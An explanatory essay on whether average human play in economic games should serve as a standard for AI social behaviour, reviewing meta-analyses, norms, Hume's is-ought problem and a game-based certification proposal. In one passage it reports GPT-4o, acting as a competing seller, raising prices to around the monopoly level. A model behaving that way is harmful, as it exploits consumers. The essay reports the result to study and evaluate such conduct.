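# Average human play in economic games as a standard for the social behavior of AI

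## What a human baseline is and what it can be used for

An economic game is a controlled decision task with stated payoffs, which researchers use to measure behavior such as sharing, trust and cooperation. The players are usually anonymous strangers, and the experimenter pays them based on everyone's choices. Werner Güth and two colleagues published the first experiment on the ultimatum game, a bargaining task, in 1982. Economists and psychologists have since run it and a handful of similar games with many thousands of people. In the last few years, researchers have given the same tasks to large language models, the AI systems behind products such as ChatGPT, and compared the models' choices with people's.

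A human baseline is a record of how people played a particular game, which a researcher may state as a mean, the most common choice or a full distribution. This measurement becomes a standard only when somebody decides to judge conduct against it. That decision is easy to miss because the number stays the same. If a model gives away more money than the average person did, the comparison alone doesn't show whether the model behaved better or worse than people.

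### The five games

In the dictator game, one player, the dictator, receives a sum of money, such as $10, and makes the game's only decision, which is how much to give to the other player, the recipient. A dictator who cares only about money keeps all of it. Because the recipient cannot respond, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) treat the gift as a pure measure of prosociality in *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*.

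In the ultimatum game, a proposer offers a division of a sum, which a responder can accept or reject. If the responder accepts, both receive their shares; if the responder rejects, both receive nothing. The prediction for self-interested players comes from backward induction, which means solving the last move first. A responder who wants only money accepts any positive amount, and a proposer who foresees this offers the smallest amount the rules allow. A proposer who doubts that the responder thinks this way will offer more, out of caution rather than kindness, so a large offer is weaker evidence of generosity than a large gift in the dictator game. *Strategic Reasoning and Sensitivity to Stakes in the Dictator and Ultimatum Games* (Polachek, Romano and Tonguc, 2026) uses the difference between the two games to test strategic reasoning.

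The trust game, which Berg, Dickhaut and McCabe introduced in 1995, adds a gain from cooperation. A sender and a receiver each start with $10. The sender passes on some amount *x*, the experimenter triples it, and the receiver returns *y* out of the 3*x*. The sender ends with 10 − *x* + *y* and the receiver with 10 + 3*x* − *y*. A self-interested receiver returns nothing. A sender who expects this sends nothing, and both end with $10, though they would have had $40 between them if the sender had passed on everything. Researchers read the share sent as trust and the share returned as trustworthiness.

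The public goods game puts a similar problem to a group. In a common version each of four players holds 20 points, keeps some and puts the rest, *c*, into a pool. Every point in the pool pays 0.4 points to each player, the contributor included, so that a player earns

20 − *c* + 0.4 × (the sum of all four contributions).

A player who contributes a point loses 0.6 points on balance, while the group as a whole receives 1.6. A self-interested player therefore contributes nothing. The four players earn 20 points each if nobody contributes and 32 each if everyone contributes everything. A free rider among three full contributors earns the most, 44 points.

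In the prisoner's dilemma, two players choose at the same time whether to cooperate or defect. In one recent benchmark, each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player more points whatever the other does. Repeating the game lets players reward cooperation and retaliate against defection, but this doesn't sustain cooperation between purely self-interested players who know the game ends after ten rounds. Both defect in round ten because no later round can bring reward or retaliation. Their choices in round nine can't change that, so they defect then too, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier round. Each player ends with 10 points, compared with 30 if both had always cooperated.

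### Where the human numbers come from

People depart from these predictions in all five games. The benchmark just mentioned, SILICA, is a test suite for groups of AI agents. Bin Tareaf (2026) built it around published human results and calls them anchors in *Benchmarking large language model agent societies against human behavioural distributions*.

| Game | Purely self-interested choice | Human anchor |
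|---|---|---|
| Dictator | Give nothing | 28% of the sum given |
| Ultimatum | Offer the minimum, accept any positive amount | 40% offered, 16% of offers rejected |
| Trust | Send nothing, return nothing | 50% sent, 37% of the available money returned |
| Public goods, ten rounds | Contribute nothing | 50% contributed in round 1, 15% in round 10 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, ten rounds | Defect throughout | Average cooperation between 20% and 50% |

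Several of these anchors are averages of averages. The ultimatum figures come from *Cultural differences in ultimatum game experiments* (Oosterbeek, Sloof and van de Kuilen 2003, published in *Experimental Economics* in 2004), a meta-analysis, or statistical pooling of earlier studies. It covers 75 results from 37 papers and counts each experiment in one location as a single data point. The mean of the mean offers was 40.4%, and the mean rejection rate was 16.2%. Of the 75 results, 28 came from the United States, and 64% came from subjects who were mostly students of economics or business. The median sum at stake was $10. The rejection rate was about 13 percentage points higher when responders had to state in advance which offers they would refuse, instead of answering an actual offer. Oosterbeek and colleagues call averages a crude summary and regret that the papers seldom reported how widely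 offers varied.

The baseline for the trust game comes from *Trust games* (Johnson and Mislin, 2011), which pooled 162 replications with more than 23,000 participants. Their earlier working paper, *Cultures of Kindness*, covered 84 replications and found that senders sent 51% of their money on average and receivers returned 37% of what they received. Averages in individual experiments ranged from 9% to 89% for sending and from 17% to 56% for returning. At the mean return rate, a sender who gives $5, which is tripled to $15, gets back about $5.50 and ends only about 50 cents ahead of a sender who kept everything.

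The 28% average for dictator games comes from Christoph Engel's 2011 meta-study. FORRT's *Dictator games*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists one reanalysis, by Zhang and Ortmann in 2014, which found Engel's results robust with one important exception. Some experiments let the dictator take money from the recipient as well as give it. Engel found that this option had no statistically significant effect, but Zhang and Ortmann found a significant one. The average gift thus depends partly on which choices the dictator is offered.

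The human baseline for public goods games rests on a pattern that has recurred for decades. Contributions start at moderate levels and fall over successive rounds, which Kurzban (2001) called a very consistent finding. Fischbacher and Gachter (2010) noted that free riding increases over time under different payoffs and in different groups of participants. The cause is less settled. In an experiment by James Andreoni, cooperation resumed after the game was restarted, which should not happen if players were simply learning that free riding earns them more.

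The prisoner's dilemma has no single human baseline, only a range of cooperation rates, which Bin Tareaf takes from Mengel's *Risk and Temptation* (2018), a meta-study of 96 studies with more than 3,500 participants. Cooperation varies with the payoffs, so a cooperation rate means little without its payoff table. In one-shot games, an index of the risk of cooperating while the other player defects best explains the variation. In games with a fixed number of rounds, an index of the temptation to exploit a cooperator best explains it.

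Bin Tareaf also warns that most of the subjects whose play produced the anchors came from WEIRD societies (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic), and that play in the ultimatum game in particular varies a good deal between societies.

### Mean, most common choice and distribution

The average gift in the dictator game would be 28% if every dictator gave 28%, but also if 56% of dictators gave half and the rest kept everything. In the second case, a model that copied the mean would give an amount that no dictator gave.

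A mean from a real experiment also doesn't show how individual choices were distributed. In *The determinants of trust* (Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues, 2024), 7,236 adults in representative samples from six rich countries played the trust game, each with 10 units of money to send or keep. On average, they sent 60%. The mean would be the same if everyone sent 6 units, or if four in five people sent 5 units and the rest sent all 10. In the second case, the most common choice would be 5 units, and a model that always sent 6 would match the mean exactly even though no person sent that amount.

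What counts as a match depends on the form of the baseline. To compare means, Bin Tareaf sets a margin in advance: 5 percentage points either way for dictator gifts and ultimatum offers, 7 for the trust game, and 10 for public goods contributions. A model passes only if the whole 90% confidence interval for its difference from the human mean lies inside the margin. This is stricter than requiring only that no difference be detected, since a real difference can go undetected in a small, noisy sample. Bin Tareaf acknowledges that the test is still weaker than a comparison with the distribution of individual human decisions.

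One game in the benchmark does have a distribution as its anchor. In the 11–20 game, each of two players requests a whole number of points from 11 to 20 and receives it, and a player who requests exactly one less than the other gets a bonus of 20 points. The most common human request is 17. Bin Tareaf measures how far a model's choices are from human choices by the Wasserstein distance, divided by the width of the scale. This distance is the smallest average shift in choices that turns one histogram into the other. The same measure shows how the model that always sends 60% in the trust game differs from the imaginary population of senders. Moving all the senders' choices to 60% requires shifting 80% of them by 10 points and 20% by 40 points, an average of 16 points on a 100-point scale, even though the error in the mean is zero.

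Similar averages can measure different things. Receivers in the study by Kovacs and colleagues returned 34% of the available money, and Johnson and Mislin report 37%, but the two percentages are of different totals. Kovacs and colleagues include the receiver's own starting money, while Johnson and Mislin count only the tripled transfer, so returning a third is more generous by Kovacs and colleagues' measure. The 16% rejection rate in the ultimatum game likewise depends on the offers responders received. A model that receives only generous offers will reject few of them, whatever its threshold. For this reason, Bin Tareaf also gave responders a fixed set of nine offers, from 10 to 50 points out of 100.

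### What people do, what they approve of, and what they ought to do

Every form of human baseline records a descriptive norm, which is what people in a group typically do, rather than an injunctive norm, which is what they approve or disapprove of. Johnson and Mislin illustrate the difference with corruption: a person may believe that others condemn it and still see them engage in it. They cite an experiment by Cristina Bicchieri and Erte Xiao in which dictators learned what others thought they should do, or what others actually did. When the two conflicted, dictators tended to follow what others did.

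Researchers can measure injunctive norms separately from behavior. Niszczota and Antoniou use a method that Erin Krupka and Roberto Weber developed. Participants rate every possible split of £10, from very socially inappropriate to very socially appropriate, and earn a bonus if their rating matches the most common one. Because the bonus rewards guessing the shared view correctly, the ratings reflect what participants think the group approves of, which may differ from their own opinions. For the dictator game, Niszczota and Antoniou take the social norm to be giving half, well above the 28% that people give on average.

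The two figures are compatible, and a simple model that Niszczota and Antoniou borrow from earlier work shows why. A player's utility is the money kept, minus a penalty for falling short of the norm that grows with the square of the shortfall. Let a dictator give a share *g* of the sum, let the norm be one half, and let γ stand for how much this dictator minds breaking it. For gifts below one half, utility is

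(1 − *g*) − γ(½ − *g*)².

The dictator gives until the loss from giving one more cent equals the guilt it removes, which happens at *g* = ½ − 1/(2γ). With γ = 5 the gift is 40%, with γ = 2 it is 25%, and with γ at 1 or below it is zero. Every dictator in this population accepts the equal split as the norm but gives less. The model is too simple, since it can't account for a person who gives exactly half. But it shows that average behavior may be the injunctive norm reduced by self-interest. A standard based on the average would then include that reduction.

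A normative ideal is what people ought to do according to a moral theory, regardless of what they do or approve of. Under a theory that people with equal claims should get equal shares, a dictator in the dictator game should give half, even in a society where everybody gave nothing and nobody objected.

### Four uses of a baseline

The simplest use of a human baseline is to describe how a model behaves. Polachek and colleagues gave ten language models the instructions from an earlier ultimatum experiment in villages in northeast India. Four models consistently offered a larger share than the villagers had, two consistently offered a smaller one, and the other four offered more or less depending on the sum at stake. Mei and colleagues' comparison of ChatGPT with human players can be used in the same way. Such comparisons don't establish whether a model's behavior is good or bad, so any well-documented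 group of people can serve as the baseline, provided the reader knows which group it is.

If researchers instead use the model as a human surrogate, to predict or simulate what people would do in place of human subjects, every departure from the baseline is an error, and excess generosity is as much an error as excess greed. A good surrogate must also respond to changes in the game as people do. For example, the villagers offered smaller shares as the stakes rose. Only one of the ten models showed a similar steady decline, and its offers were far lower than the human ones.

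A baseline can also set a minimum, so that an AI should treat others at least as well as ordinary people do. Only departures in the worse direction then count against the AI, and whoever applies the standard has to decide which direction is worse. For dictator gifts and contributions to a public good, giving less than people do seems worse. The choice is much less clear for rejections in the ultimatum game, where people reject 16% of offers. A model that never rejects an offer might be considered forgiving, or easy to exploit with low offers.

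Finally, a baseline can set a target, meaning that the model should do what people do, no less and no more. A surrogate must match human behavior too, so the two uses are easily confused. But a surrogate should reproduce human stinginess because it is used to predict how people behave, and that reason doesn't apply to a model that divides real money between real people. In the public goods game, a group that contributes as people do earns an average of 26 points per person in the first round and 21.8 in the tenth. Each person would earn 32 if everyone contributed fully and 20 if no one contributed. The fact that people play this way is not enough reason to make AI systems do the same.

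### An AI dictator that gives half

Suppose that a model plays the dictator game with $10 and always gives $5, where people average $2.80.

Described without praise or blame, the result is that the model gives 22 percentage points more than the human mean and, unlike people, always gives the same share. Someone might then ask whether the wording of the instructions or the model's training produced the equal split.

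The model fails as a human surrogate because its average gift of 50% is well outside the 23% to 33% range that Bin Tareaf's margin allows. An economist who used the model to forecast what recipients would get from human dictators would overstate the amount by nearly 80%.

If the human mean is a minimum, the model passes with room to spare, and the surplus of $2.20 calls for no explanation.

If the mean is a target, the model fails again, by as much as a model that gave 60 cents. To meet the target, it would have to give the recipient $2.20 less. That may sometimes be the right thing to require, for instance when the money belongs to a principal (the person or organization on whose behalf the model acts) who would rather keep more of it. The average of 28% is not enough to decide whether it is right, because it measures what people did with their own money.

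The same $5 departs from the descriptive norm but fits the injunctive one, since people believe others find an equal split most appropriate. It is also right under a moral theory of equal shares, provided the two players have equal claims. Under a theory that gives priority to whoever has less, the right split depends on which player is poorer, which the rules of the game do not specify.

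## Reasons to judge AI by ordinary human play

An AI that divides money could be judged by a moral theory, its users' wishes or the instructions of whoever owns the money. The five arguments for comparing it with ordinary people instead concern predictability, moral disagreement, the cost of a choice, the availability of human data, and the needs of researchers who use a model in place of human participants.

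### Predictability

People plan by assuming that others will behave roughly as usual. A driver goes through a green light because cross traffic normally stops at a red one. If AI systems also behave as people typically do, people can rely on the expectations they already have.

In the third book of *A Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), David Hume argued that conventions depend on what people expect of each other. Two men rowing a boat pull together without any promise, each because he expects the other to. Hume thought respect for property began the same way, with people leaving others' goods alone because experience had taught them to expect the same in return. He conceded that a single just act can do harm, as when a good man restores a fortune to a miser, but he thought the benefit comes from the whole scheme, which requires people to follow the rule even when an exception looks better.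 By this reasoning, an AI that departs from a convention whenever it sees an improvement could do harm even if each departure looks good on its own.

Behavior can be predictable without being typical, though. A model that gives half in every dictator game is easier to predict than a person, who may give nothing, half or something in between. *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (2026) used a single inferred belief to predict what models would do, and that belief accounted for 60% to 90% of the variation in the actions of highly capable models. Predicting the more capable models also took less information about the setting. People could learn such a model's habits even if their own were different.

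People also expect different things of machines than of other people, so a machine that behaves like a person may surprise them. Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025), in *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, had 72 students play for money in groups of three. Each player picked a number from 0 to 100, and the player whose number was closest to two thirds of the average won. The students chose 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude, mainly because more of them chose zero against the models. Zero is the number that perfectly rational players would pick. Outside games, *Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) found that people expect different responses from an AI than from a human to the same query.

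One reply is that expectations about machines are new and often wrong. Both chatbots in the number game chose 50, so students misjudged their opponents if they picked zero because they expected flawless reasoning. Some activities also require any newcomer, human or machine, to follow local practice. *Mimetic vs Anchored Value Alignment in Artificial Intelligence* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2018) gives the example of entering a busy road. Drivers in some parts of the world wait for a gap, while in others they push in, and traffic keeps flowing because drivers on the main road expect it and make room. A self-driving car would cause accidents if it pushed in where nobody expected it, and would block the side street if it waited where no gap ever came.

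The argument from predictability is strong for conventions like these and weak for the dictator game, where the recipient makes no decision and so has no plans that an unusual gift could upset. The trust game lies in between, because there predictability supports the human average much better as a minimum than as a target. A sender decides how much to risk based on what receivers usually return, so a receiver that returns less betrays that expectation. Returning more leaves the sender better off than planned, and the only loss is that senders who expect ordinary returns will send too little.

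### Moral disagreement

Philosophers disagree about how things should be shared, so a developer who builds one theory into a widely used model imposes it on people who reject it. A human baseline comes from the choices of many people, and the developer can't adjust it to suit their own views. This argument is stronger if moral disagreement is permanent. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy can't be measured on a common scale. Spizzirri (2025), in *The Specification Trap*, draws on Berlin to argue that no consistent formula can represent human values completely. If no weighting of these values is correct, a developer can't justify building in one theory by claiming that it weighs them correctly.

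This reasoning also counts against the baseline, because averaging people's choices itself weights values that supposedly share no scale. Spizzirri adds that recorded choices are ambiguous, since the same choice may reflect a deep commitment, a whim, a wish to conform or a misunderstanding.

Somebody must also decide whose choices to record, and on which questions. *Grounding Value Alignment with Ethical Principles* (Kim, Donaldson and Hooker, 2019) discusses the Moral Machine, a website that collected over 30 million responses to dilemmas about whom a self-driving car should save. Its designers could answer a worry about racial bias by saying that the scenarios left race out. Kim and colleagues reply that leaving it out is an ethical choice, and that it makes the data a less accurate picture of the culture.

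A defender can grant that the baseline isn't neutral and still prefer it to a theory that a company chose in private. Outsiders can check how people played and who the players were, and can object to the choice of population. With a published baseline, a developer whose model gives more or less than people do also has to explain why. These are reasonable grounds for using the average as a default, but not for preferring it to other public sources, such as surveys of what people approve of, which are just as independent of the developer's own morality.

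### Costly choices

Economists tend to trust choices more than opinions, because saying that fairness matters is free, while giving away $3 out of $10 costs $3. Developers train language models to produce likely text, which is a further reason to look past the models' words. Qiaozhu Mei, whose team compared ChatGPT with 108,000 people, says in *ChatGPT acts more altruistically, cooperatively than humans* (2024), an interview with the University of Michigan School of Information, that earlier tests compared only what models "say", whereas games show how they make decisions.

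*The Personality Illusion* (2025) compared models' answers to personality questionnaires with their behavior in tasks and found reason to distrust the answers. Depending on the trait, answers and behavior were related in the direction expected of humans in 45% to 62% of cases, where chance alone would give 50%. In Stanford School of Humanities and Sciences' *Study finds ChatGPT’s latest bot behaves like humans, only better*, Matthew Jackson, an economist on Mei's team, illustrates the difference between words and actions with an official who is very polite but refuses to help. GPT-4 did roughly the reverse. Its questionnaire answers placed it in the bottom third of people for agreeableness, but it tended to be more cooperative than people in the games.

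However, a language model gives up nothing by being generous. In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, that each point in their games was worth $0.50. Raising the value to $50, or even to $5,000, did not affect the results. The money was hypothetical, and the model had no use for it. In this respect an AI dictator's gift of $5 resembles a survey answer, while the human average of $2.80 comes from people who gave up money they could have kept.

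Defenders can drop the claim that a model's choices involve sacrifice and still prefer choices as evidence. A user who gives a model a budget cares what it does with the money, whether or not the model feels the loss. Researchers can also change a game's payoffs, roles and wording one at a time to see whether the model's choices follow a stable pattern.

The human average of 28% reflects both people's values and their attachment to their own money, and there is no obvious reason a model with no money of its own should have that attachment.

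### Decades of human data

Chen, Hansen and Lu (2026), in *AI Governance Grounded in Experimental Economics*, argue that terms such as "fairness" and "alignment" are too vague for a regulator to test, while games have known payoffs and half a century of human results. They note that antitrust law had the same problem with "competition" and "market power" until economists made those terms measurable. Some games also resemble what people use AI for. *Eliciting Trustworthiness Priors of Large Language Models via Economic Games* (2026) compares delegating a task to AI with the trust game. Someone who asks a model for a literature review risks citing papers that don't exist, much as the sender in the game risks losing money by trusting the receiver.

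Having plenty of data on how people play economic games doesn't make those games the right test for AI. An AI that screens job applicants, for example, never has to decide how much of $10 to give a stranger. Jackson himself said it was unclear how stable the chatbots' behavior would be or how they would act in other situations. Most of the human players in his team's study were high school and university students.

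How humanlike a model appears also depends on which feature of the human data it has to match. *BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) tested 20 models on predicting human choices and related tasks. General-purpose models predicted the population mean more accurately than models specially trained on behavioral data, but they underestimated how much people differ. The specially trained models preserved more of that diversity.

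Chen and colleagues accept that a few numbers can summarize any set of choices without being informative. They would count a profile from games as useful only if it predicts what the model does in tasks outside those games, which answers the worry about relevance by making it testable. The argument also assumes little about what the model should do, since a measure can be useful whatever result its users hope for.

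### Matching people in order to predict them

An economist who wants to forecast how customers will haggle needs a human surrogate that haggles as they do, bluffs and grudges included.

Training a model to be agreeable to use can make it worse at predicting how people play. Companies first train a base model to continue text, then usually train it further on human feedback to produce an aligned model. *Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* (Shapira, Tennenholtz and Reichart, 2026) compared 120 base models with their aligned versions on 10,050 human decisions. The decisions came from multi-round games of bargaining, persuasion and negotiation, and from two repeated matrix games, one of them the prisoner's dilemma. Each model read a game up to the point of decision, and the researchers compared the probabilities it gave to the options with the person's actual choice.

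In repeated games, base models predicted people's moves better than aligned models did in 213 of 235 comparisons. In one-shot games, aligned models predicted better, by 57 comparisons to 14. Within bargaining, aligned models were also better in the first round, by 61 to 32, but base models were better from the second round on, by 82 to 4. Shapira and colleagues suggest that feedback training pulls models toward conduct that raters approve of. People's first moves are often close to such conduct, but their later moves depend on retaliation, reputation and what the opponent did before. One limitation is that the people in the repeated games were playing against AI opponents, although none of them knew this for certain.

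A surrogate that reproduces old results may still fail in new situations, which are usually the ones forecasters care about. *General Social Agents* (2025) found that AI agents with instructions grounded in a theory of behavior predicted people well in new settings, while agents without a theory failed. Surrogates should therefore be tested on human choices they have not seen before, which means human behavior is still the standard they have to match.

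This makes the surrogate argument the most secure of the five, but also the narrowest. Shapira and colleagues distinguish a model "of" human behavior from a model "for" human use, and the argument applies only to the first kind.

### From "is" to "ought"

In the same book, Hume complained that writers on morality slip from statements about what is to statements about what ought to be without explaining how one can follow from the other. Philosophers often draw from this the general rule that purely factual premises cannot establish a moral conclusion. Kim and colleagues apply the rule to machines that imitate people. The premise that few people tell the truth does not imply that lying is ethical, nor does an average gift of 28% imply that an AI ought to give 28%.

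Adding the missing premise, that machines ought to have the values people display, would make the argument valid, but Kim and colleagues reject that premise. Most people cheat a little, and whole societies have practiced and condoned slavery. A programmer could make a machine always honest or only as honest as the average person, and the premise would require the second. Kim and colleagues also call the premise self-defeating, since people don't want to have all the values they observe in others.

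This does not weaken the surrogate argument, which makes only the conditional claim that anyone who wants to predict people ought to use a model that matches them. The forecaster supplies the goal, and whether the model matches is a question of fact. Nor does it weaken the argument from decades of data, which concludes only that games are a good way to measure and compare. Likewise, Kim and colleagues find no fallacy in the Moral Machine if it only summarizes a culture's preferences.

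The argument from costly choices treats those choices as evidence of what people value, which is also a factual matter. Hume's problem of deriving an "ought" from an "is" arises only if someone adds that an AI should share those values, whatever they are.

Predictability leads to an "ought" with the help of the moral premise that one should not upset plans others have reasonably made. Typical conduct enters the argument as a fact about what people are relying on. In Kim and colleagues' analysis of the busy road, for example, local custom helps to settle whether pushing in is safe and whether other drivers have implicitly consented to it. Hume asked, in a note on ingratitude, whether breaking a general rule is always wrong simply because it is an exception. The predictability argument implies that it is wrong when somebody was relying on the rule.

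The argument from moral disagreement is the most open to objection. It relies on the premise that when moral theories conflict, developers should defer to how people behave. But the conflict alone gives no reason to defer to behavior rather than to considered opinion, a vote or the user's own instructions.

Because of the gap between "is" and "ought", the way people play on average is not enough reason to make that play a target for AI, but this objection does not defeat all five arguments. Using the average as a minimum also requires a moral premise, that an AI should treat people no worse than they treat one another. This premise is much easier to accept than one that forbids an AI to treat people better.

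Courts have long had to decide in negligence cases whether common practice shows what people ought to do. In a 1903 case about a railway brakeman injured when a freight train stopped with a jolt, the US Supreme Court accepted that "what usually is done may be evidence of what ought to be done" (opinion reproduced by Justia). But the Court set the standard at reasonable prudence, whether or not people usually met it. Common practice is good evidence when the people who follow it know the work and bear the consequences of their mistakes. The way anonymous students divide $10 in a laboratory is much weaker evidence of how an AI should divide things.

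### Disapproving of one's own conduct

Even if developers accept the disputed premise and want an AI to follow people's values, average conduct is a doubtful guide, because people often disapprove of what they themselves do. In the dictator game, the average gift is 28%, well short of the half that people approve of. Kim and colleagues also cite evidence from behavioral research that people describe their own wrongdoing in ways that excuse it and, after cheating, tend to forget the moral rules they broke. An AI that imitated people faithfully would do the same.

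People can sincerely accept a standard and still give in to temptation, so the 28% doesn't necessarily show what they really think of the equal split, even though praising it costs them nothing. People also sometimes give up money to express disapproval, as when a responder rejects a low offer in the ultimatum game, although wounded pride may explain some rejections just as well as a belief in fairness does.

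The objection is a reason not to judge AI by average conduct, but it doesn't prove that we should judge AI by what people approve of instead. Many people find deception unethical, but that is also a fact about people, so Hume's question applies to it too. People have approved of terrible things, which is one reason to consider moral ideals that depend on neither conduct nor approval.

### The Chen, Hansen and Lu proposal

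Chen and colleagues use human data but don't make the average a target. They want evaluators to test a language model as an economic agent before it makes consequential decisions. The evaluator first chooses games that resemble the model's job. These might be a repeated game between two sellers for a model that will set prices, or a trust game for one that will manage other people's money.

The model then plays in every role, under varying payoffs, and states what it expects the other player to do. From its answers the evaluator estimates its social preferences, the weight its choices give to other people's payoffs. In the version that Lu and colleagues tested, a player's utility is

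(1 − κ) × (own expected payoff, given beliefs about the other player)
+ κ × (own expected payoff if the other player used the same strategy)
− α × (expected amount by which the other player is ahead)
− β × (expected amount by which the player is ahead).

The weight on universalization, κ, is for judging an act by what would happen if everyone in the same position did it. The other two weights are for inequality aversion. Envy, the dislike of having less than others, has the weight α, and guilt, the dislike of having more, has the weight β.

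A simplified trust game shows how choices reveal guilt. The receiver can keep the gains, ending with 80 points to the sender's 20, or share them so that both get 50. Leaving universalization aside, keeping is worth 80 − 60β, where β is the strength of the receiver's guilt about being ahead, here by 60 points. Sharing is worth 50, so the receiver shares if β is above 0.5. If sharing gives both players 70 points instead, the receiver shares if β is above about 0.17. A receiver who shares in the second case but not in the first has a β between about 0.17 and 0.5. Among 112 people in an experiment by Boris van Leeuwen and Ingela Alger, 27% shared in the first case and 51% in the second. Real choices are noisier, so the estimation assumes only that players choose an option more often the more utility it offers.

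The evaluator can now compare the model's weights with those of people. GPT-4o's weight on guilt, for example, was two to three times the human level. If the comparison shows a problem, the developer can pick the weights the model should have, use the formula to calculate the best action under many different payoffs, and retrain the model on those examples. Lu and colleagues needed only a few hundred examples to produce two new versions of GPT-4o, one based on self-interest alone and the other on self-interest combined with universalization. They did not design either version to copy average human play.

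Retraining on simple games evidently carries over to some other tasks, though not completely. Chen and colleagues report that the universalizing version's score for resisting prompts meant to defeat its safety training rose from 0.22 to 0.84, but it invented facts as often as before. The researchers also had two copies of a model act as competing sellers. When the instructions favored protecting profits, the original GPT-4o raised prices to around the monopoly level. The universalizing version charged the least, but Lu and colleagues report that its prices were still above the competitive level.

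Certification would cover one version of a model, along with its instructions, tools, field of use and authority to make decisions. Changing any of these could require a new test. Accredited evaluators would test the model through controlled access, so the firm would not have to publish its code or training data. To stop developers from training a model to recognize famous games and play them nicely, evaluators would vary the payoffs and descriptions and look for "fair" play that stays the same whatever the stakes.

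Chen and colleagues suggest two ways to give firms a reason to take part. Under a safe harbor, a developer that disclosed information about its training rewards, passed the tests and documented trials in a controlled environment would be legally presumed not to have been negligent, though an injured party could try to rebut the presumption. A stricter regime would require insurance for high-impact systems, which would give insurers their own reasons to demand certificates.

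The passing grade need not be based on human play. Chen and colleagues would let a public safety board hold pricing agents to competitive prices and test whether agents that allocate benefits treat claimants alike regardless of identity. Human players might do badly on both. Spizzirri would object that even the utility formula makes a moral assumption by placing envy, guilt and universalization on a single scale. Chen and colleagues claim only that explicit weights give courts and citizens something definite to dispute, not that their formulas are morally correct. Under a safe harbor, that dispute would have legal consequences, because the board's passing grade would help determine when a developer is presumed to have been careful enough.

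## Moral ideals that could replace the human average

A safety board that doesn't want to use average human play as its passing grade could base the grade on one of several ideals that philosophers and economists have proposed: the largest total payoff, priority to the worst off, equality, universalization, or principles that everyone could accept. When followed strictly, these ideals lead to different choices in the same simple games, which defenders of the human average can use as an argument for keeping it.

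### The largest total and the worst-off player

Utilitarians judge an act by the total welfare it produces. If dollars stand in for welfare, a utilitarian player adds up everyone's payoffs and ignores who gets them. In the trust game, a utilitarian sender passes on all $10 because the experimenter triples it. A utilitarian receiver then has no reason to return any of it, since returning money doesn't change the total. In the dictator game, every gift is equally good for the same reason. If a dollar does more good for someone who has fewer dollars, and the players were equally well off before the game, equal splits become best.

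*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan et al., 2024) examines the economist John Harsanyi's formal argument for adding up welfare. Suppose that every person, and the AI that chooses for them, follows the standard axioms of rational choice under risk, and that they all have the same beliefs. Suppose also that the AI prefers one outcome to another whenever everyone does. The AI must then rank outcomes by a weighted sum of people's utilities. Harsanyi argued that the weights should be equal, because someone who didn't know which person they would become should treat every possibility as equally likely.

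Zhi-Xuan and colleagues doubt that people can always rank their options, for instance when two careers offer very different kinds of life. They also argue that comparing one person's gain with another's requires a moral argument, which rational choice theory doesn't provide.

The philosopher John Rawls rejected utilitarianism partly because it allows large gains for some people to outweigh serious losses for others. In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), he proposed that inequalities of wealth are just only if they benefit the worst-off members of society. Applied to a game, this means making the lowest payoff as high as possible. A trust game receiver who got the full $30 would have to return $20, or 67%, so that both players ended with $20. People return about 37%. However, Rawls meant his principle for the basic institutions of a society, not for choices in a $10 experiment.

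### Inequality aversion

Economists devised inequality aversion to explain how people behave, not to say how they should. Fehr and Schmidt (1999), in *A Theory of Fairness, Competition and Cooperation*, wanted one model to cover both the generosity of bargaining experiments and the selfishness of experimental markets. With *n* players, player *i* has the utility

*U*ᵢ = *x*ᵢ − αᵢ/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ, 0) − βᵢ/(*n* − 1) × Σ max(*x*ᵢ − *x*ⱼ, 0),

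where *x*ᵢ is the player's own payoff and each sum runs over all the other players. The first sum adds up how far others are ahead, weighted by envy (α), and the second how far they are behind, weighted by guilt (β). Fehr and Schmidt assume that envy is at least as strong as guilt, and that β is at least 0 and less than 1. A player with a β of 1 would throw away a dollar just to be less far ahead, which they find very implausible. They also leave out people with a negative β, who enjoy being ahead. They believe such people exist, but found that they have almost no effect on the results of the experiments in question.

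In the dictator game, giving away a dollar costs the dictator $1 and narrows the gap by $2. A dictator therefore gives half if β is above 0.5 and nothing if it is below. No single value of β makes 28% the best gift, although a population in which 56% of dictators had a β above 0.5 would give 28% on average. Fehr and Schmidt concede that explaining some dictators' choices requires a formula in which guilt isn't proportional to the gap.

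An envious player who is behind will give up $1 to lower the other player's payoff by (1 + α)/α dollars, which is $1.25 when α is 4. In the ultimatum game, the same player rejects any offer below α/(1 + 2α) of the sum, which is about 44% when α is 4.

Guilt can be defended as a moral ideal, since it leads people who are ahead to share. Envy is much harder to defend, because it can lead a player to make both sides poorer. In the model, a player compares their own payoff with everyone else's but doesn't care about inequality among the others, so an AI that followed the model could ignore a badly unequal division between two strangers. The most promising part of the model as a standard for AI is guilt, extended to inequality among other people.

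### Universalization

In 1785, Immanuel Kant wrote that people should act only on principles they could will to become universal laws. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics*, a 2026 paper on machine ethics, interprets this as a test for contradiction. Its example is Karli, who wants to get money by making a false promise. If everyone did this, promising would not exist as a practice, so a promise would get Karli nothing. Her plan fails the test because it could not work if everyone adopted it, whether or not the world would be worse off.

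Alger and Weibull (2013), in *Homo Moralis*, use payoffs instead. Let π(*x*, *y*) be the payoff from choosing *x* when the other player chooses *y*. A player with universalization weight κ has the utility

*u*(*x*, *y*) = (1 − κ) × π(*x*, *y*) + κ × π(*x*, *x*).

The last term is what the player would earn if the other player made the same choice. With κ at 0 the player is selfish, and with κ at 1 the player does whatever would be best if everyone did it. The two terms conflict in the public goods game, where a player who contributes a point loses 0.6 points, but each player would gain 0.6 if all four contributed one. The player therefore contributes everything if κ is above one half and nothing if it is below.

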